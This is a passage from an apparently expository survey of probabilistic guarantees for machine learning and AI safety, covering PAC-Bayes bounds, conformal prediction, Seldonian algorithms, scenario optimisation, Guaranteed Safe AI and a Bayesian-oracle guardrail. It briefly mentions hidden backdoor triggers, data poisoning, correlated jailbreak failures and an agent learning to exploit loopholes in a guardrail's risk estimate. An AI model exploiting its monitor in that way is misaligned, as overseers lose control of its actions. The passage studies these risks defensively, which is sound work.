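Markov's inequality is much more useful here than before because step 4 applies it to an exponential, so the permitted chance of failure enters the bound only through its logarithm. In the example, lowering that chance from 5% to one in a million adds only about half a percentage point to the bound. For the same reason, choosing among several draws loosens the bound only slightly. If the developer draws ten models from $\rho$ and keeps the best, giving each a failure probability of $\beta/10$ covers all ten at once and adds about 0.1 points. Selection can weaken a privacy guarantee far more,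 because there the choice itself can reveal information.

As with individual epsilons, the failures could be concentrated among the models with small margins.

### Fixed and varying penalties

To use the bound, a developer has to calculate $\rho(\theta)$, the probability density with which the recipe produces the drawn model. For ordinary neural network training, this requires the same infeasible integral as the privacy loss of the final weights. Researchers therefore add a last step with a known distribution. They train the network to weights $w$, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight. The prior is the same kind of noise around other weights $v$.

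Write $\mu$ for the distance between $w$ and $v$ divided by $\sigma$. The term for the drawn model is then

$$\ln\frac{\rho(\theta)}{\pi(\theta)}=\frac{\mu^2}{2}+\mu z,$$

where $z$ is a standard normal variable that depends on the noise drawn. This is exactly the formula for the privacy loss of Gaussian noise.

Rivasplata and colleagues proved a general theorem with this varying term in 2020. Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) replaced the term with a Rényi divergence, which averages over all models and so does not depend on the draw. For Gaussian noise, their penalty is $\mu^2$. With $\mu=10$, it is always 100, while the 2020 penalty is typically between 40 and 60. The 2021 version also has a larger logarithmic term, but this adds only about 0.002 with 5,000 examples and a failure probability of 5%.

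On paper, then, the fixed penalty is usually worse. Viallard and colleagues nonetheless obtained better results with it when they trained networks to make the bounds small. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing. Their procedure had two phases:

1. Train a network on half of the training data, and use its weights after each pass through that half as the centre of a candidate prior.
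2. On the other half, pick the best candidate, then refine the weights by minimising the bound itself.

The second half of the data can be used to choose the prior because the bound includes an added term, the logarithm of the number of candidate priors, that makes it hold for all of them at once.

They compared four disintegrated bounds in 24 settings, averaging over 400 drawn networks in each, and theirs was the tightest in 20. In one Fashion-MNIST setting with very little noise, the networks were wrong on about 10% of test images. The new bound on the error rate was 10.9%, while the other three were between 83% and 99%. The varying term had disturbed the training, because fresh noise changed the penalty at every step, and the term ended up in the tens of thousands. With a learning rate 100 times lower, the weights stayed near the prior and the four bounds were nearly equal. On MNIST with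 the most noise, the bounds ranged from 1.82% to 1.88%.

The bounds for one network were tighter than a bound for the average network, at 1.1% against 3.3% in one MNIST setting. Calculating the average training error exactly would take infinitely many networks, so the bound for the average includes an extra margin to allow for using only 400.

The winning penalties were often in single digits, while the second half of the data had 25,000 or 30,000 examples. The second phase had therefore barely changed the network, and the bound was close to an ordinary test on data the first phase had not used.

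However, Viallard, Emonet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* that the varying term depends only on the drawn model and the data, so it may track the gap between that model's training error and true error more closely. They use the term to derive bounds in which the developer can choose how to measure a model's complexity.

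Bastian and colleagues combine the two ways of avoiding an average. Earlier work drew majority votes at random, with a new set of voter weights for every prediction. Bastian and colleagues draw the weights once and prove disintegrated bounds for the resulting fixed vote. In their classification experiments, the fixed votes were competitive with the randomised ones in accuracy and guarantees, and took less time to train. Their guarantees were also much tighter than those from the factor of two and its refinements.

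### Coverage on average and coverage obtained

*Conformal prediction* gives a model's predictions a margin of error by outputting a set of answers that should contain the true one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) introduces it through the *split* method, which works as follows for a model that predicts a number.

1. Train the model $f$ on one part of the data and hold back $n$ calibration points.
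2. For each calibration point, record the size of the model's error, $|y-f(x)|$.
3. Sort the errors and let $q$ be the $k$-th smallest, where $k$ is $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ rounded up.
4. For a new input $x$, output the interval from $f(x)-q$ to $f(x)+q$.

With $\alpha$ at 10%, the interval contains the true answer with probability at least 90%, because the error on the new point is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ errors. This guarantee holds however bad the model is, though a poor model produces wide intervals.

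The 90% is an average over training data, calibration data and new points, which statisticians call *marginal coverage*. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, describe the worst case this allows, in which nine predictors in ten always cover the truth and the tenth never does. A *training-conditional guarantee* instead concerns the coverage of the predictor actually obtained.

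For the split method, we can calculate the distribution of this coverage. Take the trained model as fixed, and assume that no two errors are exactly equal. For each calibration point, consider the share of future errors that will be smaller than the error on that point. These shares are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The predictor's coverage is the share that belongs to the $k$-th smallest error, and the $k$-th smallest of $n$ uniform numbers follows a Beta distribution:

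$$\text{coverage}\sim\mathrm{Beta}(k,\;n+1-k).$$

For a target of 90%, this gives:

| Calibration points | Average coverage | One predictor in twenty covers less than |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.5% | 78.4% |
| 100 | 90.1% | 84.8% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| 10,000 | 90.0% | 89.5% |

This calculation does not involve the trained model. An unlucky seed or an unrepresentative training set can make the intervals wide, but only an unlucky calibration set can make the coverage low. The developer can control that risk by collecting more calibration points or setting a higher coverage target. With 1,000 points, taking about the 916th smallest error instead of the 901st gives 95% confidence that this predictor has at least 90% coverage.

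Bian and Barber cite a simpler bound by Vladimir Vovk, which also holds when errors can be equal. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the predictor misses at most a fraction $\alpha+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/2n}$ of new points. For 100 calibration points and 95% confidence, this bound guarantees only 77.8% coverage, compared with 84.8% from the Beta distribution.

Coverage here is still an average over inputs. A predictor with 90% coverage may have much lower coverage for a particular kind of patient, and no method can guarantee 90% for every individual patient without further assumptions.

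### When the predictor obtained can fail completely

Unlike the split method, which trains on only part of the data, *full conformal prediction* trains on all of it. For a new input, it tries every possible answer, retrains the model with that input and answer added to the data, and keeps the answer if the model's error on it is not unusually large. The marginal guarantee is again 90%, provided that the training method does not depend on the order of the data.

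For full conformal prediction, Bian and Barber prove that the worst case can really occur. Whenever the inputs come from a continuous distribution, there is a training method for which the predictor misses at least a share $1-1/n^2$ of new points, with probability at least

$$\alpha-6\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n}}.$$

With a million data points and a coverage target of 90%, at least 7.8% of training sets produce a predictor that covers almost nothing. Collecting more data only brings this figure closer to 10%.

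Their training method assigns every data point a position on a clock face. To predict the answer for one point, it adds up the positions of all the other points. If the sum lands in a certain sector covering about a tenth of the clock, the prediction is absurdly high, and otherwise it is 0. Each training point has a different set of other points, so only about a tenth of the training points get absurd predictions, and the errors look normal. For any new point, the other points are always the whole training set, so if that set's sum lands in the sector, every new prediction is absurdly high.

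Nobody would use this method, so Bian and Barber also simulated ridge regression, a standard form of linear regression, with a very small penalty on large coefficients. They used 500 data points, a target of 90% and between 125 and 1,000 input variables, and ran 200 trials for each number of variables. The coverage of full conformal prediction stayed close to the target except at 500 variables. When there are as many variables as data points, the fitted model is extremely sensitive to individual points, and coverage was well below 90% in a large fraction of those trials. The split method trains on only 250 points, so its model has this sensitivity at 250 variables, but its coverage stayed close to the target even there.

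This pointed to *stability* as the missing condition. A training method is stable in this sense if removing one data point $i$ rarely changes a prediction by much:

$$\Pr\bigl[\,|f(X)-f_{-i}(X)|\le t\,\bigr]\ge1-\nu,$$

where $f_{-i}$ is the model trained without that point, and $t$ and $\nu$ are small. The clock method violates this badly, because a single point can move the sum anywhere. Bian and Barber left open whether stability would be enough. According to Cheng, Liang and Barber (2026), in *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training*, Liang and Barber have since proved that full conformal prediction does have training-conditional coverage under a stability assumption.

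Like differential privacy, stability limits the effect of one training record, but on a prediction rather than on the probabilities of the training procedure's outputs. Both are properties of the procedure, so a developer cannot establish either by inspecting the finished model.

### Calibrating while training

Cheng and colleagues propose a method for models that learn from a stream of data, such as language models trained in a single pass. The method tests the current model on each new data point before training on it, so the developer does not have to hold any data back. To decide whether a candidate answer belongs in the prediction set, the method compares it with every past data point, each time using the model as it was just before training on that point. For a target of 90%, the method rejects the candidate if the candidate fits worse than the past point in at least about 90% of these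 comparisons.

Without any stability assumption, this rolling method guarantees a marginal coverage of $1-2\alpha$, or 80% for a target of 90%. Cheng and colleagues show that the factor of two is unavoidable, even for independent data. For the predictor obtained from $n$ independent data points, they prove that with probability at least $1-\beta$ the share of new points missed is at most

$$2\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\beta)}{\alpha^2(n+1)}}.$$

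With a million data points and 95% confidence, this allows the predictor to miss up to 22.4% of new points. The method needs far more data than the split method for such a guarantee, because $\alpha^2$ is in the denominator.

The guarantee approaches the original target if the model's ranking of two data points by how well they fit rarely changes after an initial period. In a simulation of linear regression with 200 variables and 40,000 data points, the actual coverage was very close to the target.

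The guarantee applies to prediction sets built from the whole sequence of models. A developer who deploys only the last model and discards the others can no longer make the comparisons that the theorem requires.

### Testing the finished model

The disintegrated bounds require a known density for the drawn model, and the repair of full conformal prediction requires a stable recipe. The split method requires neither, because it treats the trained model as fixed and measures it on data not used in training. The same approach works for any failure that a tester can recognise.

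Suppose that a fixed model fails on a share $p$ of the inputs it will meet in use. If testers draw $n$ of these inputs independently, the model passes every test with probability $(1-p)^n$. This probability falls as $p$ rises, and it reaches 5% when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\le\frac{-\ln0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A model with a failure rate above $3/n$ would pass all $n$ tests less than 5% of the time. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. For 99% confidence, the limit is about $4.6/n$. If one test fails, the 95% limit rises to about $4.7/n$.

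Only the choice of test inputs is random in this rule, so the testers do not need to know the training recipe, the seed or the data. The two recipes in the earlier example both average a 0.1% failure rate. A single test would expose the rare model that always fails, but the model that fails on one input in 1,000 would pass 3,000 tests about 5% of the time.

The 95% describes how reliable the testing rule is, as with any confidence interval. Here the Bayesian answer happens to be almost the same. After $n$ passes, someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely will be 95% sure that the rate is below about $3/(n+1)$.

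The test inputs have to be new to the model and resemble the inputs it will meet in use. The rule also assumes that the model behaves the same way in testing and in use. If developers use the test to choose among models, they need a wider margin. With 20 candidates, the limit for a chosen model with no failures is $\ln(20/0.05)/n$, or about $6/n$, because 20 models have 20 chances to pass by luck.

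Google's memorization test of VaultGemma found no matches in about a million samples of training text. If the samples were chosen at random, the rule gives an upper limit of about 3 in a million on the share of training sequences that the model would reproduce in this test. The model trained on 12.7 billion sequences, so it could still have memorized up to about 38,000 of them.

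## What the probability in an AI safety bound is taken over

Several research programmes try to attach a probability to the claim that an AI system is safe. Seldonian algorithms and the scenario approach take the probability over the data a developer happened to collect. Guaranteed safe AI takes it over events in a model of the world, and a proposal for a Bayesian oracle takes it over what a system observes as it runs. Even when the probabilities look similar, they support different conclusions about one deployed system.

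### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, wanted users of machine learning to be able to rule out behaviour they don't want. The user supplies a function $g$ that is positive for any model that behaves unacceptably, and a small probability $\delta$. An algorithm $a$ turns data $D$ into a model $a(D)$. It is *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, if

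$$\Pr[g(a(D))\le 0]\ge 1-\delta.$$

Only $D$ is random here, though it may include the random numbers that training uses. If someone collected many datasets and trained a model on each, at most about a fraction $\delta$ of the models would be unacceptable.

Thomas and colleagues considered two other formulations. One would require a given model to be safe with probability $1-\delta$, which they reject because a given model is either safe or not, so the probability is 0 or 1. The other would require the algorithm's data to support the conclusion that the model is safe. But an algorithm that searches many models for one that looks safe will often pick one that isn't. The chance of failure can reach $\delta$ times the number of candidates, so with a $\delta$ of 5% and twenty candidates, it can reach 100%.

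Their algorithms avoid this by testing a single candidate on separate data. The version for linear regression works as follows.

1. Set aside 80% of the data for the test.
2. Use the other 20% to choose one candidate model that should predict well and seems likely to pass the test.
3. On the test data, calculate an upper confidence limit for the undesirable behaviour.
4. Return the candidate if this limit is acceptable, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

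For a quantity that varies over a range of width $b$, Hoeffding's inequality gives the upper limit as the average over $m$ test cases plus

$$b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Suppose a model is allowed to fail on at most 5% of cases, there are 10,000 test cases, and $\delta$ is 5%. The margin is then 1.2 percentage points, so the candidate passes only if it fails on at most 3.8% of the test cases.

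An unsafe candidate has at most a 5% chance of passing the safety test, however it was trained. A bad training seed can produce an unsafe candidate, but that candidate passes only if the test data happen to make it look safe. Split conformal prediction divides the risk in the same way.

The guarantee counts "No Solution Found" as a safe outcome, so its bound does not apply to returned models alone. Suppose 1,000 teams use such an algorithm. For 900 of them, the candidate is slightly unsafe and passes the safety test at most 5% of the time. For the other 100, it is safe and passes 80% of the time. The teams then get up to 45 unsafe models and about 80 safe ones. At most 4.5% of the teams get an unsafe model, so the guarantee holds, but up to 36% of the *returned* models are unsafe. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes Seldonian algorithms as certifying with high probability that the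 solution they return meets its constraints. That is too strong once we know that the algorithm has returned a solution.

A team that gets no solution may also adjust its method and try again. If it tests ten unsafe candidates, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes can reach 40%.

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods tended to overpredict men's grades and underpredict women's. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 of each other, with approximately 95% probability. The probability is approximate because they used Student's t-test, which needs less data than Hoeffding's inequality but assumes that averages are normally distributed. They call such algorithms *quasi-Seldonian*. In a related task with five definitions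 of fairness, only their algorithms reliably enforced all five. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each violated at least one.

Their other experiment adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The constraint was that a new dosing policy must not make low blood sugar more common than it was under the old policy. An ordinary algorithm often broke this constraint, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never broke it in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. By the rule for tests without failures, 200 clean trials put the algorithm's failure rate below about 1.5%, at 95% confidence, for that simulated patient. Researchers can rarely check a probability over training by repeating the training, but here they could because the simulator made each repetition easy.

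### The scenario approach

In the *scenario approach*, which control engineers use, an engineer picks $d$ numbers, such as the settings of a controller, to minimise a cost while meeting a requirement in each of $N$ observed situations, called scenarios. Let $x^*$ be the resulting design and $V(x^*)$ the probability that it violates the requirement in a new situation. The scenarios must be independent draws and the problem convex, which means roughly that a blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, then prove that

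$$\Pr[V(x^*)>\epsilon]\le\Pr[B<d],$$

where $B$ is the number of failures in $N$ independent trials that each fail with probability $\epsilon$.

The bound involves two probabilities. The first, $\epsilon$ (unrelated to the epsilon of differential privacy), is a failure rate of the finished design over new situations. The second, limited by the right-hand side, is the chance that the $N$ scenarios were so unrepresentative that the design fails at a rate above $\epsilon$.

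For example, three numbers define the strip of smallest vertical width that contains 1,650 random points in a plane. With about 99.999% confidence, the strip contains at least 99% of the distribution the points came from.

When $d$ is 1, the right-hand side becomes $(1-\epsilon)^N$, the chance that a model with failure rate $\epsilon$ passes $N$ fresh tests. So an engineer can fit one number to the scenarios and still treat them as fresh tests. Fitting more numbers requires more scenarios. With ten, the same 99% and the same confidence require 2,942 scenarios, and 99.9% requires 29,513. Higher confidence requires comparatively little extra data. For the strip, using about 2,900 points instead of 1,650 would lower the chance of an unrepresentative sample from one in 100,000 to one in 10 billion.

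Many problems have far more adjustable numbers than they really use. In *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization* (2016), Campi and Garatti therefore let the risk figure depend on the solution. They count the *support constraints*, the scenarios whose removal would change the design. If there are $k$ of them, the design can normally be rebuilt from those $k$ scenarios alone, and the other $N-k$ are rather like tests that it has passed. For a chosen failure probability $\beta$, they solve

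$$\frac{\beta}{N+1}\sum_{m=k}^{N}\binom{m}{k}t^{m-k}=\binom{N}{k}t^{N-k}$$

for $t$ between 0 and 1, and set $\epsilon(k)=1-t$. With $s^*$ as the number of support constraints found, the guarantee is

$$\Pr[V(x^*)>\epsilon(s^*)]\le\beta.$$

They tested this on the smallest sphere around 1,000 random points in 100 dimensions, a problem with 101 adjustable numbers. With $\beta$ at one in a million, the older bound allows up to 15.17% of the distribution to lie outside the sphere. Only 28 points touched the surface, so the newer bound lowers that figure to 6.71%. The true share outside was 3.67%. In 500 repetitions, the number of points touching the surface (the support constraints) ranged from 20 to 43, and the newer bound held every time.

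The 6.71% is an ex post bound, and it has the same weakness as the individual epsilons in DP. The probability $\beta$ is taken over all possible samples, so it is not the probability that the bound fails *given* 28 support constraints. *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization* (Garatti and Campi, 2023) proves that no useful conditional claim is possible from the data alone.

Their example has a common type of constraint and a rare type with probability $q$. A design with a single support constraint arises only if all the scenarios, or all but one, are of the rare type, and it then violates almost every constraint of the common type. With $q$ at 1%, every such design fails in at least 99% of new situations. With 20 scenarios, the probability of getting such a design is about $2\times10^{-37}$, so it adds almost nothing to $\beta$. But an engineer who did see one support constraint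 would be wrong to trust the low risk figure.

Garatti and Campi conclude that unconditional claims are for judging algorithms and conditional claims for judging solutions. A conditional claim needs a prior, but a fairly weak one about how often each number of support constraints occurs is enough for useful results.

Another option is to collect more evidence about the design itself. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) does this by adding fresh test scenarios to the wait-and-judge calculation. Software such as *Scen-Opt* (2026) now automates the basic calculation for convex problems. For nonconvex problems, counting the support constraints can take time exponential in $N$, according to *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (2025). Training a neural network is a nonconvex problem, and even if it were convex, the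 bound based on $d$ would require billions of scenarios for a network with a billion weights.

### Checking a fixed system against a world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of methods with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then provides checkable evidence that the system meets the specification. In its probabilistic form, the result for a system $s$, a world model $W$ and a specification $\varphi$ is

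$$\Pr_W[s\text{ violates }\varphi]\le p.$$

The probability covers events inside $W$, such as a sensor failing or a pedestrian stepping into the road. The probability does not depend on the training recipe, and a retrained system would need a new check. The bound applies to the deployed system itself, but it is only as accurate as $W$.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept several strengths of evidence. The strongest is a formal proof that covers every input. A verifier may also provide a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes correct as computation increases but may be wrong if the developer stops early.

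They argue for all this because testers can miss serious failures, and because someone could hide a trigger in a model so that finding it is cryptographically hard. In their simplest example of a quantified claim, an autonomous car drives a million miles without intervention, and they infer that its failure rate is *probably* below one in a million miles. This inference is weak, since a car with exactly that failure rate has a 37% chance of completing the million miles without intervention. The 95% upper confidence limit is about three failures per million miles. Even this limit applies only while conditions stay the same, and they mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars.

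They suggest that engineers can get lower figures by combining components. If two detectors each miss at most one danger in 100, and their failures are independent, both miss at most one danger in 10,000. If they miss exactly the same dangers, the figure stays at one in 100. Independence is hard to get with AI models. In Chang and colleagues' jailbreak experiments, failure rates correlated at 0.779 even between models with different pretraining data.

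Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the proposal only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the real world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers work directly on which threats worry them and why. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers have known the practical limits of formal proofs for decades, and doubts that such proofs will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, calls these the two most substantive critiques and defends the approach.

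The definition partly addresses the objection. It requires the world model to include every effect that matters for the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. It also allows a distribution over several world models. But the verifier only checks the system against the model it has, so it can't establish whether that model leaves out something important about the world. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as an area for research, including systems that meet their specification with a guaranteed probability. It also notes that a guarantee can apply to only some modules of a system, which would make the world model easier to build.

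### A bound for an uncertain world model

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start from the problem that nobody knows which world model is right. Their system gives each of many theories of the world a prior probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations come in. Before an agent acts, a guardrail calculates how harmful the action could be under any theory that is still plausible.

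The method depends on the true theory staying plausible. Let $P(i^*)$ be its prior probability. Bengio and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its posterior probability never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$. The proof uses the reciprocal of this posterior, which never rises on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$.

The guardrail then ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a share $\alpha$ of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta P(i^*)$, the true theory stays in this set with probability at least $1-\delta$. In that case, for every action at every time,

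$$\Pr[\text{harm}\mid\text{true theory}]\le\max_{i\text{ in the set}}\Pr[\text{harm}\mid\text{theory }i].$$

For example, take four theories that each start at 25%, and set $\delta$ to 10% and $\alpha$ to 2.4%. After some observations, the agent proposes an action:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm under the theory | In the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% | Yes |
| B | 30% | 0.5% | Yes |
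| C | 8% | 20% | Yes |
| D | 2% | 90% | No |

The bound on harm is 20%, whereas averaging over the theories would give 3.6%. The $\delta$ of 10% is a probability over the observations, which the true theory generates. Before the system has seen anything, the chance that misleading observations will ever push the true theory out of the set is at most 10%. Someone who accepts the priors and has seen *these* observations gives theory D a 2% chance of being true. If D is true, the bound is wrong and the action will probably cause harm.

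Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed distribution. After enough observations, the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability gives a valid upper limit on the probability of harm. The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough, so it can't establish a numerical limit for a system at a particular moment.

The experiments tested the guardrails on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold. With 1,024 theories, all equally likely at the start, a guarantee at a $\delta$ of 5% would need an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well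 as averaging over the theories.

At larger values of $\alpha$, the bound held more often than the theorem requires, but mostly for safer actions. When an action's true chance of causing an explosion was 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger.

Each bound also covers only one action. With a limit of 10% per action, the agent often died even when the guardrail was given the true theory. An agent that takes 25 actions with a 10% risk each has a 93% chance of dying.

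The guardrail checks the agent's actions, so the bound does not depend on how developers trained the agent, which is an advantage for a deployed system. But exact Bayesian updating is infeasible for realistic theories, and Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate it with a neural network. The bound would then also depend on the errors of that network, which is one random outcome of a training procedure. They list this as an open problem, along with the possibility that the agent learns to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate. The theorem also assumes that the true theory is among those considered, and choosing $\alpha$ requires a lower limit on that theory's prior probability.

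### How far the comparison with differential privacy goes

All these bounds require a probability distribution, and its source largely determines how much the figure is worth:

| Bound | What is random | Where the distribution comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Noise and choice of batches | The developer generates it |
| Seldonian algorithms | The data | Unknown, but the data must be independent draws that represent later use |
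| Scenario approach | The scenarios | The same |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Events in the world model | Whoever builds the world model |
| Bayesian oracle | Observations over time | The true theory, which must have a positive prior |

Seldonian algorithms that use Hoeffding's inequality come closest to DP, because their proofs hold for every distribution of the data, much as DP holds for every dataset. But their guarantees assume that future data will resemble past data, for example that next year's patients will resemble last year's. No one can ensure this the way a developer ensures that the noise in DP-SGD is independent.

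Nobody knows how likely an ordinary training run is to yield a safe model. If a developer says a training recipe has a 1% chance of producing a dangerously misaligned model, that figure is either an estimate from repeated runs or a judgement. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is at most 1%, the developer would need about 300 runs, none of which produced a dangerous model, and a test that reliably recognises such a model. This isn't feasible for the largest models, so for them the figure can only be a judgement.

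DP does imply something about safety in one special case. Its inequality holds for every set of outputs, including the set of all unsafe models, whatever the definition of unsafe. Suppose an attacker slips one poisoned sequence into VaultGemma's training data. With an epsilon of 2,

$$\Pr[\text{unsafe}\mid\text{poisoned}]\le 7.4\,\Pr[\text{unsafe}\mid\text{sequence blanked out}]+1.1\times10^{-10}.$$

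If the recipe produces an unsafe model once in a million runs without the sequence, it does so at most about 7.4 times in a million with it. DP limits how much one sequence can change the risk, but it doesn't establish the original one-in-a-million figure. The protection also weakens quickly with several poisoned sequences, as it does with repeated text.

The comparison is also weaker on severity. DP limits the size of the privacy loss in nearly every draw, but a 1% limit on the chance of an unsafe model does not limit how unsafe the model can be in that 1% of cases. It could be anything from slightly too rude to disastrous.

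Thomas and colleagues draw a similar distinction. Their Seldonian algorithms limit the probability that a model's unfairness exceeds a level the user chose, whereas some earlier fairness methods limit how unfair a model can be but not that probability.

The Hoeffding test provides some protection against severe failures. In the earlier example, the limit on the failure rate was 5% and the margin was 1.2 points. A model with a true failure rate just above 5% passes with probability at most 5%. At a true rate of 6.2%, one full margin above the limit, that probability is at most $0.05^4$, or about six in a million. Models that exceed the limit by more are even less likely to pass, much as larger privacy losses are less likely with Gaussian noise.

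But this works only for harm that shows up in the test average. A model that causes a catastrophe on one input in a billion and otherwise behaves perfectly would almost certainly pass a test of 10,000 cases. The average counts all failures equally unless the user weights them, and weighting catastrophes heavily widens the range $b$, which widens the margin. If a catastrophe counts as a million ordinary failures, the margin with 10,000 test cases is a million times larger, and no model can pass.

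Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that regulators set a separate limit on the yearly frequency of each size of accident. Engineers call this a *societal risk curve*. The curve would account for severity directly, but developers would need evidence about the rarest and worst accidents, for which there are the fewest observations. They also want developers of the riskiest systems to provide a *safety case*, an argument that the system is safe, with quantified guarantees from theory, testing or both. A probability in a safety case is useful only if the developer specifies whether it is taken over training runs, inputs or events in a world model, or expresses the developer's own uncertainty.

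## One flawed model in many copies, and what testing can rule out

A one-in-a-million chance of failing on a query can describe two different training recipes. Every model from recipe A fails on one query in a million, and its failures are independent. With recipe B, one training run in a million produces a model that fails on every query, and all other runs produce models that never fail.

A popular model runs as thousands of identical copies, so a single draw may answer a billion queries. The expected number of failures is then 1,000 for either recipe. With A, the actual number is between 900 and 1,100 about 99.8% of the time. With B, it is almost certainly 0, but it has a one-in-a-million chance of being a billion.

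The average doesn't show this because it multiplies the number of failures by their probability, so a near-certain thousand failures and a very unlikely billion come out equal. If each failure costs 1,000 dollars, a company using A can set aside a million dollars and carry on. A company using B will almost certainly pay nothing, but it has a very small chance of owing a trillion dollars, which no company could pay.

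### When the difference matters

B is the better recipe if the developer can see failures and withdraw the model. A bad draw from B fails on its first query, so a developer who withdraws it after 100 failures cuts the expected number of failures from 1,000 to 0.0001. Withdrawing a model from A doesn't help, because the next draw fails just as often.

But B is worse when nobody can withdraw the model in time or undo the harm. Google can't recall the copies of VaultGemma that people have downloaded, and recalling them would not restore a person's privacy. B is also worse when harm grows faster than the number of failures. A hospital can cope with one wrong dose from its dosing software, but if every hospital in a country gets wrong doses on the same morning, there may not be enough staff to treat the patients.

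Backup copies of the same model don't help with B, because a bad draw in training corrupts both the copy that answers a query and the copy that checks the answer.

### Programs as random picks

Engineers faced this problem in ordinary software. To make flight control more reliable, they considered having several teams write the same program independently and letting the programs vote. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models each program as a random pick from all the programs that programmers might have written to the same specification.

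Let $v(x)$ be 1 if the program at hand gives a wrong output on input $x$, and 0 otherwise. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of the whole population of programs that fail on $x$, and let $Q$ be the distribution of inputs in use. The failure rates of this program and of the average program are then

$$\int v(x)\,dQ\qquad\text{and}\qquad p=\int\theta(x)\,dQ.$$

Eckhardt and Lee compare this to hardware, where people want to know how reliable their own device is but usually have to predict it from tests of other devices of the same type.

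Their main result concerns programs that fail together. Two independently written programs both fail on a random input with probability

$$\int\theta(x)^2\,dQ=p^2+\sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $\theta$ over inputs. Independent writing therefore leads to independent failures only if every input is equally hard. In one of their examples, no program fails on about 99% of inputs, up to 10% of programs fail on the hardest ones, and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. Two such programs fail together on about 6 inputs in a million, roughly 145 times as often as independence would imply. To bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion takes 17 programs, whereas independence predicts 5. They had to invent the values of $\theta$, because nobody had measured them.

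If recipe A's failures fall on different queries in every model, $\theta$ is one in a million for every query, as it is for B. So $\theta$ cannot distinguish the two recipes, but it can be used to calculate the benefit of separate draws. On average over draws, a majority vote of three separately trained models from B would be wrong on about 3 queries in a trillion, while a vote of three copies of one draw would still be wrong on one in a million.

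Real language models are unlikely to behave this way. Chang and colleagues found that separate runs of one recipe mostly fail on the same jailbreak prompts, so $\theta$ varies a lot from prompt to prompt. Voting also makes failure more likely on queries where more than half of the models fail. If 60% of models fail on a query, a majority vote of three models fails 65% of the time, and a vote of five fails 68% of the time.

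### Software that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, apply the idea of a random pick to a program that may have no faults. One of the researchers had helped assess the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Either of two systems can shut down the reactor. One relies on about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim they are faultless, so it was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it might be free of design faults.

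Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect". It is either perfect or not, but they define the probability of imperfection, $p_B$, by imagining a random selection from all the programs that the same problem and the same development process could have led to. If $p_A$ is the chance that the complex system fails on a random demand, then

$$\Pr[\text{both fail}]\le p_A\,p_B.$$

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid here, although multiplying two failure rates usually isn't. Whether the simple backup system is perfect does not depend on which demand comes up, so the complex system's failure on a demand is no evidence about whether the backup is perfect. The bound is conservative because it is calculated as if an imperfect backup always fails when needed.

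With $p_A$ at one in 1,000 and $p_B$ at 1%, the bound is one in 100,000. This is again an average over draws. There is a 99% chance that the backup is perfect and no design fault ever stops the shutdown. If the backup is imperfect, the failure rate may be one in 1,000 for the life of the plant.

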